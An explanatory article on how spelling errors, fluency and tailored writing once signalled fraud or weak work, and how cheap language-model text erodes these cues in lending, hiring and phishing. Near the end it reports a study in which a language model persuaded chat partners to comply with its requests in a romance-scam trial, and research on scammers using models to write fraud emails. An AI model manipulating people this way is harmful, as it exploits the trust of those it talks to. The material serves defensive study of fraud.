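# When errors, odd phrasing and hedging stop revealing deceit or poor work

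## What are surface cues of untrustworthiness, and how reliable were they?

A surface cue is a feature of wording or presentation that a reader can notice without checking the content, such as a spelling mistake, an odd turn of phrase, or a string of hesitant qualifiers. Readers have long used such cues to judge whether a message is honest, a study is sound, or a student has understood the material. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let people produce smooth, confident text with very little effort, which has changed how much these cues reveal. How much this change matters depends on how reliable the cues were before, and their record was more uneven than the usual advice about spotting liars and frauds suggests.

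### Validity, reliance and the likelihood ratio

Suppose an email with a bank's logo begins "Dear costumer", continues "we has detected unusual activity on you're account" and asks for a password. Most recipients delete it, largely because of the spelling. The misspelling is the cue. The hidden quality, which the recipient wants to know but cannot see, is whether a fraudster sent the message. *Cue validity* is how strongly misspellings go with fraud across all the bank emails that people receive. *Cue reliance* is how much weight the recipient gives a misspelling. People can rely heavily on a cue that has no validity or overlook one that does.

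The psychologist Egon Brunswik built a general model of judgment around this split in the middle of the twentieth century. His lens model places the cues between the hidden quality and the judge, like a lens the judge looks through. A cue's validity is its correlation (a number from −1 to 1) with the hidden quality, and reliance is its correlation with the judge's verdict. Accuracy is the correlation between verdict and truth. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) applied the model to lie detection, using the amount of detail in a story as an example. Liars give somewhat fewer details (a correlation of −.20 between detail and lying), and judges tend to disbelieve stories that lack detail (−.37 between detail and a verdict of lying). Detail is therefore a valid but weak cue, and judges use it in the right direction.

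For a yes-or-no cue such as a misspelling, a ratio is handier than a correlation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the cue is when the suspicion is true than when it is false:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{suspicion true})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{suspicion false})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue carries no information. To get the new odds after seeing a cue, the reader multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio. Suppose misspellings occur in 30% of fraudulent bank emails and 2% of genuine ones, and one bank email in a hundred is fraudulent. The ratio is 30/2, or 15, so a misspelling raises the odds of fraud from 1:99 to 15:99, a probability of about 13%.

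Misspelling is an inaccurate cue by most standards. About 87% of misspelled emails are genuine, and 70% of fraudulent emails contain no misspelling. The cue is still useful, because a 13% chance of fraud is enough to justify phoning the bank before typing a password, given how minor a phone call is compared with an emptied account. Correct spelling is much less informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, so it lowers the chance of fraud only from 1% to roughly 0.7%.

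The value of misspellings as a sign of phishing (sending fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender) depends as much on how often honest senders misspell things as on how often phishers do. People tend to forget the rate among honest senders, which differs a great deal from one group to another.

### Why readers lean on wording at all

People rely on surface cues partly because checking the substance takes longer. Checking whether a bank really sent an email takes a phone call, and checking a study's statistics can take days. Noticing a misspelling takes about a second and happens whether the reader intends it or not. Good prose also used to require schooling, time or a paid editor, which gave it some value as a costly signal, meaning a display that is informative because it is harder for a weak or dishonest sender to produce than for a strong or honest one.

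Another, more automatic mechanism is *processing fluency*, psychologists' term for the ease with which a person takes in information. This ease seems to affect whether people judge a statement to be true. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", printed on a white background in colours that were either easy or hard to read. People called the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although the colour of the print has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

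Summaries of Reber and Schwarz's experiment often overstate how clearly its result applies to clumsy grammar. They varied the legibility of statements whose truth most participants could not have known, whereas a reader who knows the subject can rely on that knowledge. Elaborate writing doesn't automatically benefit from the effect either. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly long words made readers think the writer less intelligent. Text seems to make a better impression when it is easy to read, and correct spelling contributes to that.

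### The record from lie detection

The largest body of evidence on whether surface cues reveal untrustworthiness comes from research on lying. Most of it concerns spoken statements, typically from college students whom an experimenter has asked to lie or tell the truth, so it applies to written text only by analogy. But it is the one area where researchers have measured, for dozens of cues at once, how well each cue indicates lying and how much people rely on it.

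Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time with no training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they leaned toward belief. Because they also mistook 39% of the truths for lies, a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Hearing an ordinary observer call the speaker a liar should therefore raise the probability of a lie from 50% to about 55%. Bond and DePaulo add that this ability is not trivial relative to how little judges differ from one another. Experience does not seem to help much, as Hartwig and Bond note that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than lay judges.

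One explanation for why people detect lies so poorly is that they watch for the wrong things. In surveys, the most common belief by far is that liars avoid eye contact, and one worldwide study found that this belief ranked first in 51 of 58 countries. A competing explanation is that lying produces few visible signs. In *Cues to Deception*, DePaulo and colleagues (2003) combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues and found that many of the behaviours had weak or no discernible links to lying. Liars were less forthcoming, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Their stories also contained *fewer* ordinary imperfections than true ones, so a flawless account is not a reliable sign of honesty.

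To compare the two explanations, Hartwig and Bond collected correlations between cues and verdicts from 153 samples of speakers and checked them against the correlations between the same cues and actual lying. In the few pairs shown below, a positive number means that more of the cue goes with lying, or with a verdict of lying.

| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar (reliance) | Correlation with lying (validity) |
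|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −.37 | −.20 |
| Sounding uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Averting the gaze | .28 | .05 |
| Seeming competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Stutters, false starts, grammatical errors | .09 | .01 |

Seeming incompetent is more strongly linked to being judged a liar than any other cue in the collection, but the available evidence, from only three studies with 90 speakers, shows almost no link to actual lying. Slips of grammar and speech, in the bottom row, are the closest spoken equivalent of the misspelled email. They are essentially useless for detecting lies, and observers do not seem to rely on them much either, despite what they say in surveys about speech errors.

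Across the 57 cues with data on both verdicts and actual lying, the average size of the correlation was .25 for verdicts and .09 for actual lying. People form their verdicts from behaviour, so verdicts should track behaviour more closely than the truth does, and the gap doesn't prove that people trust cues nearly three times too much.

 

The more telling result is that the two columns line up. Cues that judges took as signs of lying tended to be the ones that really went with lying (a correlation of .59 across cues, and .72 in studies that measured both on the same speakers). On the lens model, accuracy is approximately a product of three numbers: how well the cues predict lying, how well the cues predict the verdicts, and how closely those two sets of predictions match. Hartwig and Bond's estimates are

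$$.21 = .36 \times .63 \times .93$$

People detect lies poorly mainly because the available cues only weakly predict lying. If the cues people relied on perfectly matched those that predict lying, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If lying were as predictable from its cues as the things people judge in other lens-model studies, where the average is .80, accuracy would more than double, to about .47. The estimated match of .93 rests on an assumption about uncorrelated errors. Under a more typical assumption, it falls to between .73 and .86, but the conclusion still holds. People's intuitions about liars are already roughly right, so teaching them better cues is unlikely to help much.

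Even the .09 may overstate how reliable the cues were. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke used simulations to argue that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many of the published effects. The .09 is also an average of absolute values, which is above zero unless every estimate is exactly zero, so some of it is probably noise. But DePaulo and colleagues found that cues were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed, and a fraudster has more motive than a student in a laboratory.

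### Where wording did predict conduct

Loan requests give a better test of written cues because the outcomes are recorded. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) examines requests on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another. Between April 2007 and October 2008, borrowers could write whatever they liked in a text box, and nobody checked what they wrote. Lenders funded 19,446 of the requests in the study, and about a third of those borrowers defaulted.

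The researchers trained models to predict default from the text alone, from financial and demographic data alone, and from both. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so guessing scores 50%. The model using text alone scored 66.7%, the one using financial and demographic data scored 70.7%, and the one using both scored 72.6%. Adding text to the other data raised the score by only 1.9 points, but it increased returns by $57,571 on a million dollars when the researchers used each model to pick the 1,000 most promising loans of $1,000.

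Some individual words helped predict whether a loan would be repaid. "Reinvest" was 4.8 times more likely to appear in a repaid request than in a defaulted one, and "god" was 2.0 times more likely to appear in a defaulted one. With a default rate of 35%, those ratios, taken at face value, imply a default chance of about 52% for a request containing "god" and about 10% for one containing "reinvest". Multiplying the ratios for many words would overstate the evidence, since words tend to appear together. Defaulters also wrote more about family and hardship, pleaded for help, and were more polite. Netzer and colleagues do not conclude that these borrowers were lying. Many may have believed that they would pay, and their wording may have reflected a bad situation or private doubts.

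Spelling mistakes were a much weaker predictor of repayment. In one of the paper's regressions, their coefficient is zero to two decimal places. In another, each extra mistake is associated with about 1.3% lower odds of repayment, after controlling for credit grade, interest rate and many other factors. Yet lenders seem to have cared about them. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed 231,144 Prosper listings from the same months and found that spelling and grammatical errors were associated with rejection. Among borrowers with middling credit, however, more spelling errors were associated with better funding outcomes.

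Lenders seem to have relied on spelling even though, among funded loans, it added little to predicting default once they knew the usual financial facts. The Prosper data can't show that spelling was worthless across all applicants, because default is visible only for funded loans, and lenders funded just 8.4% of the listings. If lenders funded a misspelled request only when something else about it reassured them, the misspellers who got loans were an unusually sound group, and the comparison would hide some of the cue's validity.

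Lenders were moderately good at judging the rest of the text. Netzer and colleagues compared how strongly each word was associated with default and with rejection, and the two measures correlated at .35. Lenders correctly treated "need help" as a bad sign. Phrases such as "explain why" hurt applicants' chances of funding more than the default record justified. Lenders failed to treat "God bless" and "payday loan" as bad signs, though both were associated with default.

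Cruder cues than these can also predict payment. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) found that a few easily collected variables, which people leave behind when they visit or register on a website, were as informative as credit bureau scores. They include the customer's device, the email provider, a typing error in the email address and a habit of writing only in lower case. According to the magazine Money, customers who typed their names and addresses entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals.

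### What the cues cost honest people

A cue can predict well on average and still lead lenders to treat some honest people badly. American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* raises the possibility that a phrase associated with default is also more common in one ethnic group, in which case a lender who acts on it could face a charge of discrimination. Netzer told the publication that the data were informative, and that the open questions were whether using them was ethical and legal. Spelling mistakes present the same problem, because earlier work that both Prosper papers cite links them to lower income. A lender who marks applicants down for these mistakes is therefore partly marking them down for being poor.

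The likelihood ratio shows where the unfairness comes from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that language errors appear in 50% of dishonest applications, 5% of honest applications from native speakers, and 40% of honest applications from second-language writers. The ratio is 10 for native speakers but 1.25 for second-language writers, which is close to no evidence. If one honest applicant in ten is a second-language writer, the ratio for all applicants together is about 6. A reader who applies that ratio to everyone will be right more often than one who ignores errors, but will wrongly suspect honest second-language writers eight times as often as honest native speakers.

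The evidence that people hold non-native language against the speaker is thinner than its fame suggests. In the best-known experiment, by Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar in 2010, American listeners heard trivia statements, such as that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can, and rated how true each one seemed. Some speakers were native, some had a mild foreign accent and some a heavy one. The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading out statements the experimenter had given them, so the accent was no evidence of honesty or knowledge. Statements read by native speakers still averaged 7.5 on the truth scale, against 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. In a second experiment, listeners were told that the study was about how hard-to-understand speech affects belief. The penalty for mild accents then disappeared, but the one for heavy accents remained.

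Lev-Ari and Keysar attribute this to processing fluency: accented speech takes more effort to understand, and listeners mistake that effort for doubt. The differences are small, however, and not every study has found them. Souza and Markman reported in 2013 that a foreign accent made no difference to such judgments, and Stocker found no credibility penalty among Swiss listeners in 2017. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari did find a penalty in 2021, but it shrank after listeners had spent time hearing the accent. Given these mixed results, the effect is probably weak, or depends heavily on the listeners and on how hard the accent is to follow.

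The closest test for writing is a 2020 study by Stephen Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, *Preliminary Evidence of Linguistic Bias in Academic Reviewing*. They asked academics to rate research abstracts on scientific quality, among other things. Each abstract had two versions with the same scientific content, one in standard international academic English and one that departed from it. The nonstandard versions tended to get lower ratings, but the evidence was weak enough that "preliminary" seems the right word for it.

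Comparing real papers by native and non-native authors would settle little because, as *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out, papers that differ in style also differ in content and quality. Rewriting holds the content fixed, so style cannot indicate quality, and these experiments measure only whether people rely on it anyway.

The old cues differed in how reliable and how fair they were. Some were valid, such as thin detail in a story or mention of payday loans in a loan request, and readers' judgments get worse without them. Others, such as averted eyes or an air of incompetence, were mostly just believed to be valid, so losing them does little harm. Some valid cues were also unfair, because they worked partly by picking out people who were poor or writing in their second language. When those cues fade, lenders and reviewers may lose some accuracy,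 but honest people whom the cues counted against are judged more fairly.

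## How does cheap fluent writing make a cue uninformative?

A fraudster can now use a language model to write prose as correct as a bank's for almost no money. As a result, people catch fewer frauds by looking for spelling errors. Correct spelling is also no longer a good reason to trust a message, and this second effect gets less attention but usually does more damage.

### Clean text stops reassuring

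Suppose that 10% of the emails arriving in some inbox are fraudulent, and that language errors appear in 85% of the fraudulent emails and 5% of the honest ones. All three numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the cue a good one. An error then has a likelihood ratio of 85/5, or 17. The chance that an error-free email is fraudulent is

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{no error}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.15}{0.10 \times 0.15 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.015}{0.870} \approx 1.7\%$$

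Now suppose that fraudsters take up language models and errors fall to 10% of their emails (a fourth assumption), while honest senders carry on as before. In every thousand emails, the counts change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, with errors | 85 | 10 |
| Fraudulent, error-free | 15 | 90 |
| Honest, with errors | 45 | 45 |
| Honest, error-free | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of fraud, given an error | 65% | 18% |
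| Chance of fraud, given no error | 1.7% | 9.5% |

An error is still evidence of fraud. Its likelihood ratio has dropped to 2, which means it doubles the odds, but few frauds now contain one. A reader who deletes every email with an error and trusts the rest used to fall for 15 of every 100 frauds and now falls for 90. The absence of errors has become almost uninformative. It once lowered the probability of fraud from 10% to 1.7%, and now lowers it only to 9.5%.

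Honest senders use language models too. If errors also fall from 5% to 1% of honest emails, an error becomes a strong warning again, with a likelihood ratio of 10 and a 53% chance of fraud. Error-free text remains a weak signal, still leaving a 9.2% chance of fraud. When nearly everyone's text is clean, readers can't use clean text to tell honest senders from fraudulent ones, even if the rare mistake is informative.

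The ratio can even fall below 1. If 2% of fraudulent emails and 5% of honest ones contained typos, a typo would be mild evidence of honesty. Complex prose in scientific papers seems to have undergone a similar reversal.

### Costly signals and pooling

The arithmetic takes the error rates as given, but they change with how hard it is for people to produce clean or careful writing. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the general principle for education. An employer can't see how productive an applicant is, but can see how much schooling the applicant chose to get. Spence's critical assumption is that schooling is less of a burden for productive applicants than for unproductive ones, counting time and strain as well as money. Without that difference, all applicants face the same trade-off and make the same choice, so the employer learns nothing from their schooling.

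The same logic applies to a cover letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a callback is worth $10 to any applicant, and that employers call back only people who send a letter tailored to the job. Writing one costs a strong worker $6 of effort, because she quickly sees what the job involves, and costs a weak worker $14. The strong worker gains $4 by writing the letter and the weak worker would lose $4, so only strong workers write letters and get callbacks. Employers can use this cue without knowing how much effort the letter takes, as long as they notice that people who send tailored letters tend to do well.

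Now a tool cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $0.50 for both strong and weak applicants. Each gains $9.50 by sending one, so everyone does, an outcome called pooling. If 30% of applicants are strong, then 30% of the letters come from strong applicants, and a letter has a likelihood ratio of 1. Employers who still trust letters will call back people who are no better than the average applicant, and will presumably stop rewarding letters once they notice. Applicants may keep sending them anyway, because a letter costs only 50 cents and some employers might still hold a missing one against them.

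It matters that the two costs became equal, not just that they became small. If the tool had instead cut both costs by a factor of 20, to $0.30 and $0.70, employers could in principle ask for 20 times as much tailored writing. That would again cost $6 and $14 and separate the two groups as before. With equal costs, no amount of writing would separate them.

Spence's own example has the same structure. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2, and a unit of education costs them 1 and ½ respectively. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units and 1 to everyone else, the groups separate when the weaker workers prefer no education and the stronger ones prefer $y^*$:

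$$1 > 2 - y^* \quad \text{and} \quad 2 - \tfrac{y^*}{2} > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad 1 < y^* < 2$$

If education became ten times cheaper for everyone, any threshold between 10 and 20 would work instead. Employers can't raise the threshold for writing as far, because a letter can't be more than fully tailored and few employers would read 20 letters from each applicant. So in practice, if writing becomes easy enough, letters probably stop being a useful signal even when strong workers keep some advantage.

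Losing a costly signal can benefit the people who were paying for it. If the two groups of workers in Spence's example are equally large and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the weaker workers get 1 and the stronger ones get 2 minus what they spend on education, which is less than 1.5 for every threshold that separates the groups. Both groups would therefore be better off without the signal. But the example leaves out any benefit from matching people to the right jobs, which is the main reason to worry about cover letters becoming uninformative.

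### What a tailored proposal was worth

On Freelancer.com, people post one-off jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Two research teams have used the site's internal records to study what happened to proposals when language models became available.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. To measure tailoring, they had a language model compare each proposal with the job post and score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions concern tailoring itself, such as whether the worker has clearly read the post, avoids boilerplate and understands how hard the task is. The other four concern relevant skills, experience, correct English and professional tone. The tailoring questions count double, and a proposal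 scores zero on them if it is nearly identical to another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers were willing to pay more for evidence that a worker had thought about their particular job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. When Galdin and Silbert scored the four general questions separately, employers showed no detectable willingness to pay for higher scores on them, so clean prose by itself may have had little value on this site even before ChatGPT.

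Tailoring gave employers visible evidence of effort they couldn't observe directly, which was valuable because they had so little time. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business, in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a post and writing a proposal. But the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

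The trace later disappeared. The table compares jobs posted before ChatGPT's release with jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when the site had offered its own writing tool for almost a year.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Bid cut equivalent to one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
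| Bid cut equivalent to one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completion per point of tailoring, among workers hired | 1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |

The proposals' scores spread out more than before, because those written with the site's own tool averaged 11.9 while many other workers kept sending boilerplate. So a cue can vary a great deal from sender to sender and still carry no information, if the variation comes from who used a writing tool. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer even tended to score lower. Effort still predicted five-star work about as well as it had before, but employers could no longer see it in the text.

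Employers also seem to have kept relying on tailoring after it stopped being informative. By 2024 it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well, but employers still responded to it as if it were worth a $15 discount. The evidence on completion has the same weakness as the Prosper loan records, because it covers only people whom employers chose (1,659 in the later period). But that weakness also existed before ChatGPT, when tailoring did predict success, and the later estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

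### How employers adjusted

A comparison across several years also captures other changes in coding work over that time. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a single event instead. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced, unannounced, a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply, by counting the distinctive words a proposal shares with the job post.

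Only some workers got the tool, so the researchers could compare the change in their letters with the change in everyone else's. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who already wrote well-tailored letters gained less. Someone one standard deviation above average beforehand got a little under half the average gain. The effort that tailoring takes is hard to observe, but this pattern is what one would expect if the tool were removing the advantage that used to separate workers. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback by about 5%, but that estimate didn't hold up in the team's own robustness checks.

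Larger changes occurred across the whole market, where the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The fall appeared within the first month and lasted. It was steepest for letters written with the tool (70%), but it was also substantial for letters written without it (36%). Some of those letters probably came from ChatGPT. The rest came from people who still wrote their own but got less credit for the work, because employers couldn't tell their letters from the automated ones.

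Employers who had recently hired someone on the site discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for those who hadn't. In Spence's account, employers learn from how their hires turn out, which may partly explain the difference, although few people on the site hire repeatedly. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed the change more because they knew what applications used to look like. Inexperienced employers could rely only on news about AI or the unusual number of polished letters they received, which was apparently enough to make them somewhat wary.

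Employers turned to reputation instead, meaning the site's score for a worker's past jobs and reviews. Its link with callbacks grew by 22%, while its link with final offers hardly changed. Galdin and Silbert found a similar shift in a different set of jobs over a longer period, with a better reputation becoming worth as much to employers as a $46 discount, up from $28. Relying on reputation seems sensible, since a worker can't quickly produce a history of satisfied clients. But it disadvantages newcomers, because a tailored proposal was one of the few things a capable person with no reviews could offer.

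The 52% and 22% figures are before-and-after changes in a market that every worker shared, not differences between workers with and without access, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. GPT-4, a much better model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, had come out five weeks before the launch and may have contributed to the changes. Cui and colleagues can say with some confidence that the tool made letters more tailored. It probably also caused the whole drop in the letters' value, but this is less certain.

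### Did employers start hiring worse workers?

If employers lose a good signal, they should make worse choices. To estimate how much worse, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market as if writing took no effort. In the simulation, tailoring carries no information, and employers see only the bid and a few facts about the worker, such as reputation and country. They hire workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5% and the share of jobs filled by 1.5%.

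In the model, able workers lose out for two main reasons besides the lost signal. They tend to need somewhat higher pay to take a job, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers choose mostly on price. Characteristics such as reputation and country also account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers end up about as well off as before, because they get weaker workers for less money.

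Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a successful completion stayed flat after the tool's launch, as did bids and realised wages. They suggest that employers made up for the lost information by examining work histories more closely.

The two findings contradict each other less than they seem to. The simulated fall in hiring is so small that it could easily be missed in a graph of weekly hiring rates. In Galdin and Silbert's records, the hiring rate per job after ChatGPT was 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate was 99%. The simulation's more striking result is the change in which workers get the jobs, which totals can't show. A market could fill the same number of jobs at the same wages with noticeably weaker workers. Cui and colleagues did not sort workers by ability, so their data neither confirm nor rule out the simulation's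 19% and 14% figures.

The studies do differ on wages, where a 5% drop should be easier to spot. Winning bids in Galdin and Silbert's records fell from an average of $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after it, which is close to the simulated change. But the average bid from all applicants fell by almost as much, and employers may have been posting different jobs by then. The rollout study also covers only the first five months after the launch, when the tool was producing about 17% of letters and employers still gave tailoring roughly half its former weight. The simulation describes the end of that process, when letters carry no information.

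A deeper limitation of the simulation is that Galdin and Silbert never observe ability. If a worker puts more effort into a proposal than her bid and her chances would seem to justify, they infer that effort comes easily to her and treat that as ability. "Ability" here therefore means the kind that shows up in proposals, and workers who have it are bound to lose when proposals are removed. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that the direction of the result was predictable from the model, and they present its size as the finding.

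The 3% figure needs the same caution. Reputation may reveal little about the ability that showed in proposals but still reveal other things employers want. In the study's data, it predicted five-star completion both before and after ChatGPT, so employers who switched to it were still using an informative cue. The simulation also doesn't let employers respond in new ways, such as paying for a small trial task before committing to the whole job.

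Tailored proposals seem to have lost most of their value as a signal on this site, since two teams found this using different measures and samples. It is much less clear whether employers now hire worse people. Settling that would require knowing how good the applicants are from a source other than their applications.

### Experiments where the truth is known

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked evaluators to judge the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew from the writers' backgrounds. When writers could use ChatGPT, the pitches got better and more alike, and evaluators' errors grew by 4–9%. Evaluators' demand for more expensive information, such as background investigations, also rose by about 6–9%. This is the most direct evidence that screening gets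 worse when fluent writing takes little effort, though the effect is modest.

A third set of results suggests why the damage can stay small. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters to one of four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by 39%. It also raised grades by about 0.2 standard deviations, most for weaker applicants, but did not get anyone more interviews.

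Recruiters decided mainly on the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. ChatGPT did little to improve the passages on motivation, and its longer words cancelled out its gain in clarity. It most improved standard passages such as the introduction and conclusion, which had little influence on who got an interview. In the study's model, the overall loss from worse matching is at most 0.8%. However, the students had GPT-3.5, and current models are probably much better at sounding personally motivated.

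When fluent writing becomes easy to produce, a cue can become either less or more informative. In the model that Cowgill and colleagues use, this depends on who gains most from the writing tool. If weak candidates gain more than strong ones, the two groups' pitches become more alike and evaluators make more mistakes. The opposite happens if strong candidates gain more. Across all participants, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.07). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts considerably more, and evaluators judged those writers *more* accurately when they had ChatGPT. A plausible reason is that awkward English had been hiding what the experts knew, so fluent writing helped them more than it helped non-experts, who still had little to say.

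## Can people still recognise a fraudulent message by its language?

Before language models, bad English was a common feature of phishing. *Peering into the Phish Bowl* (Neil, Dawkins and colleagues, 2023) scored 59 real phishing emails with the Phish Scale, a checklist of 23 cues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that organisations use to judge how hard a phishing email is to spot. Fifty of the emails (85%) had irregular spelling or grammar, with about four slips each. Only two cues were more common: imitating a work process (54 emails) and posing as a colleague, friend or authority (51). Neither is much use as a warning, since genuine work emails also concern work processes and come from colleagues.

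Neil and colleagues scored no genuine emails, so the 85% is only the numerator of a likelihood ratio. If 5% of genuine emails contain errors, as in the earlier example, the ratio is 17. If 20% do, the ratio is about 4.

The 85% may also be too high. The emails came from the "phish bowls" (public galleries of phishing attempts) of Taft College, the University of California, Santa Cruz and the University of Vermont. An email was included only if someone reported it as suspicious and the IT office confirmed that it was phishing. People presumably report misspelled emails more readily than clean ones. If they are three times as likely to report an email with errors, 85% among reported emails corresponds to about 65% among all phishing emails that arrive. Neil and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains only phishing that someone detected.

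### When an implausible message pays

None of the 59 emails contained an offer too good to be true. Such offers are typical of another kind of fraud, the advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune in return for a small upfront payment. These emails are so notorious that it is puzzling scammers still send them. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley argued that the emails' absurdity helps the scammer.

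Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but talking a person into wiring money takes days of correspondence. The scammer therefore loses money on everyone who replies and later backs out. A ridiculous story puts most of those people off at the start, and the few who still reply are unusually likely to pay. According to Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012), Herley accepted that a more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but argued that it would still earn less.

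The table shows how that can happen, with invented numbers. A victim pays $2,000 on average.

| | Believable email | Far-fetched email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who eventually pay | 20 | 10 |
| Income | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $50 of labour | −$10,000 | $15,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 | $39,000 | $19,900 |

The far-fetched email halves the number of victims but cuts the work by 90%. With these numbers, it is the better choice for the scammer whenever handling a reply costs more than about $22.

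In Herley's model, if potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold, because only the most promising targets are still worth pursuing.

Popular advice has stretched Herley's argument about scammers' stories to cover their spelling. Reid (2019), in *The clever reason scammers can’t spell*, an article for the University of St Andrews IT service, cites Herley and lists occasional spelling and grammar mistakes among the things scammers know to work. This also assumes that people who overlook misspellings are the ones who will pay. Some of them may be reading in their second language, and there is no reason to think such readers are especially gullible.

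Even Herley's original argument lacks data on success rates, as Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out. He counted which countries the emails mentioned, not which emails made money. Perhaps beginners send most of the "Nigerian" emails and earn almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories do well. The format could also have spread by imitation, as relatives and friends copied early Nigerian scammers who had succeeded. That would fit Herley's finding that neighbouring West African countries are the next most common settings. A scammer in Nigeria can also produce local documents and accomplices more cheaply than one pretending to be in Romania.

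Deborah Schaffer, a linguist who has studied advance-fee emails, told Dark Reading that she finds Herley's theory persuasive up to a point. But she thinks many scammers are doing their best and write bad English because they have not mastered the language (*Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?*).

Language models cast some doubt on both ideas. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that labour limits these scams, and that a chatbot could keep hundreds or thousands of conversations going at once. In the last row of the table, where replies cost little to handle, the believable email earns almost twice as much as the far-fetched one, so the scammer no longer has a reason to sound absurd.

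*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, where workers, many of them trafficked, befriend strangers for weeks before steering them to a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found and befriended targets. Because befriending takes so long, they dropped people who seemed to have little money or little interest in a new friend. This supports Herley's premise that labour makes scammers choosy, though these workers sorted people by asking questions, not by telling an unbelievable story.

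Gressel and colleagues also ran a trial in which 22 participants chatted for a week with two partners, believing both were human. Participants complied with 46% of the language model's requests and 18% of the human operator's. The sample is tiny, and agreeing to a new acquaintance's request is much less serious than handing over savings. In the operations the insiders described, senior staff take over when money is at stake, so they would still need some human labour. Still, software seems able to do much of the work that made filtering worthwhile.

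### What fraudsters did with the new tools

Scammers seem to have been keen to use language models to correct their spelling, which suggests that many of them had not been misspelling words on purpose. A team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. The team estimated that by April 2025, senders were using language models to write at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as, say, an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment.

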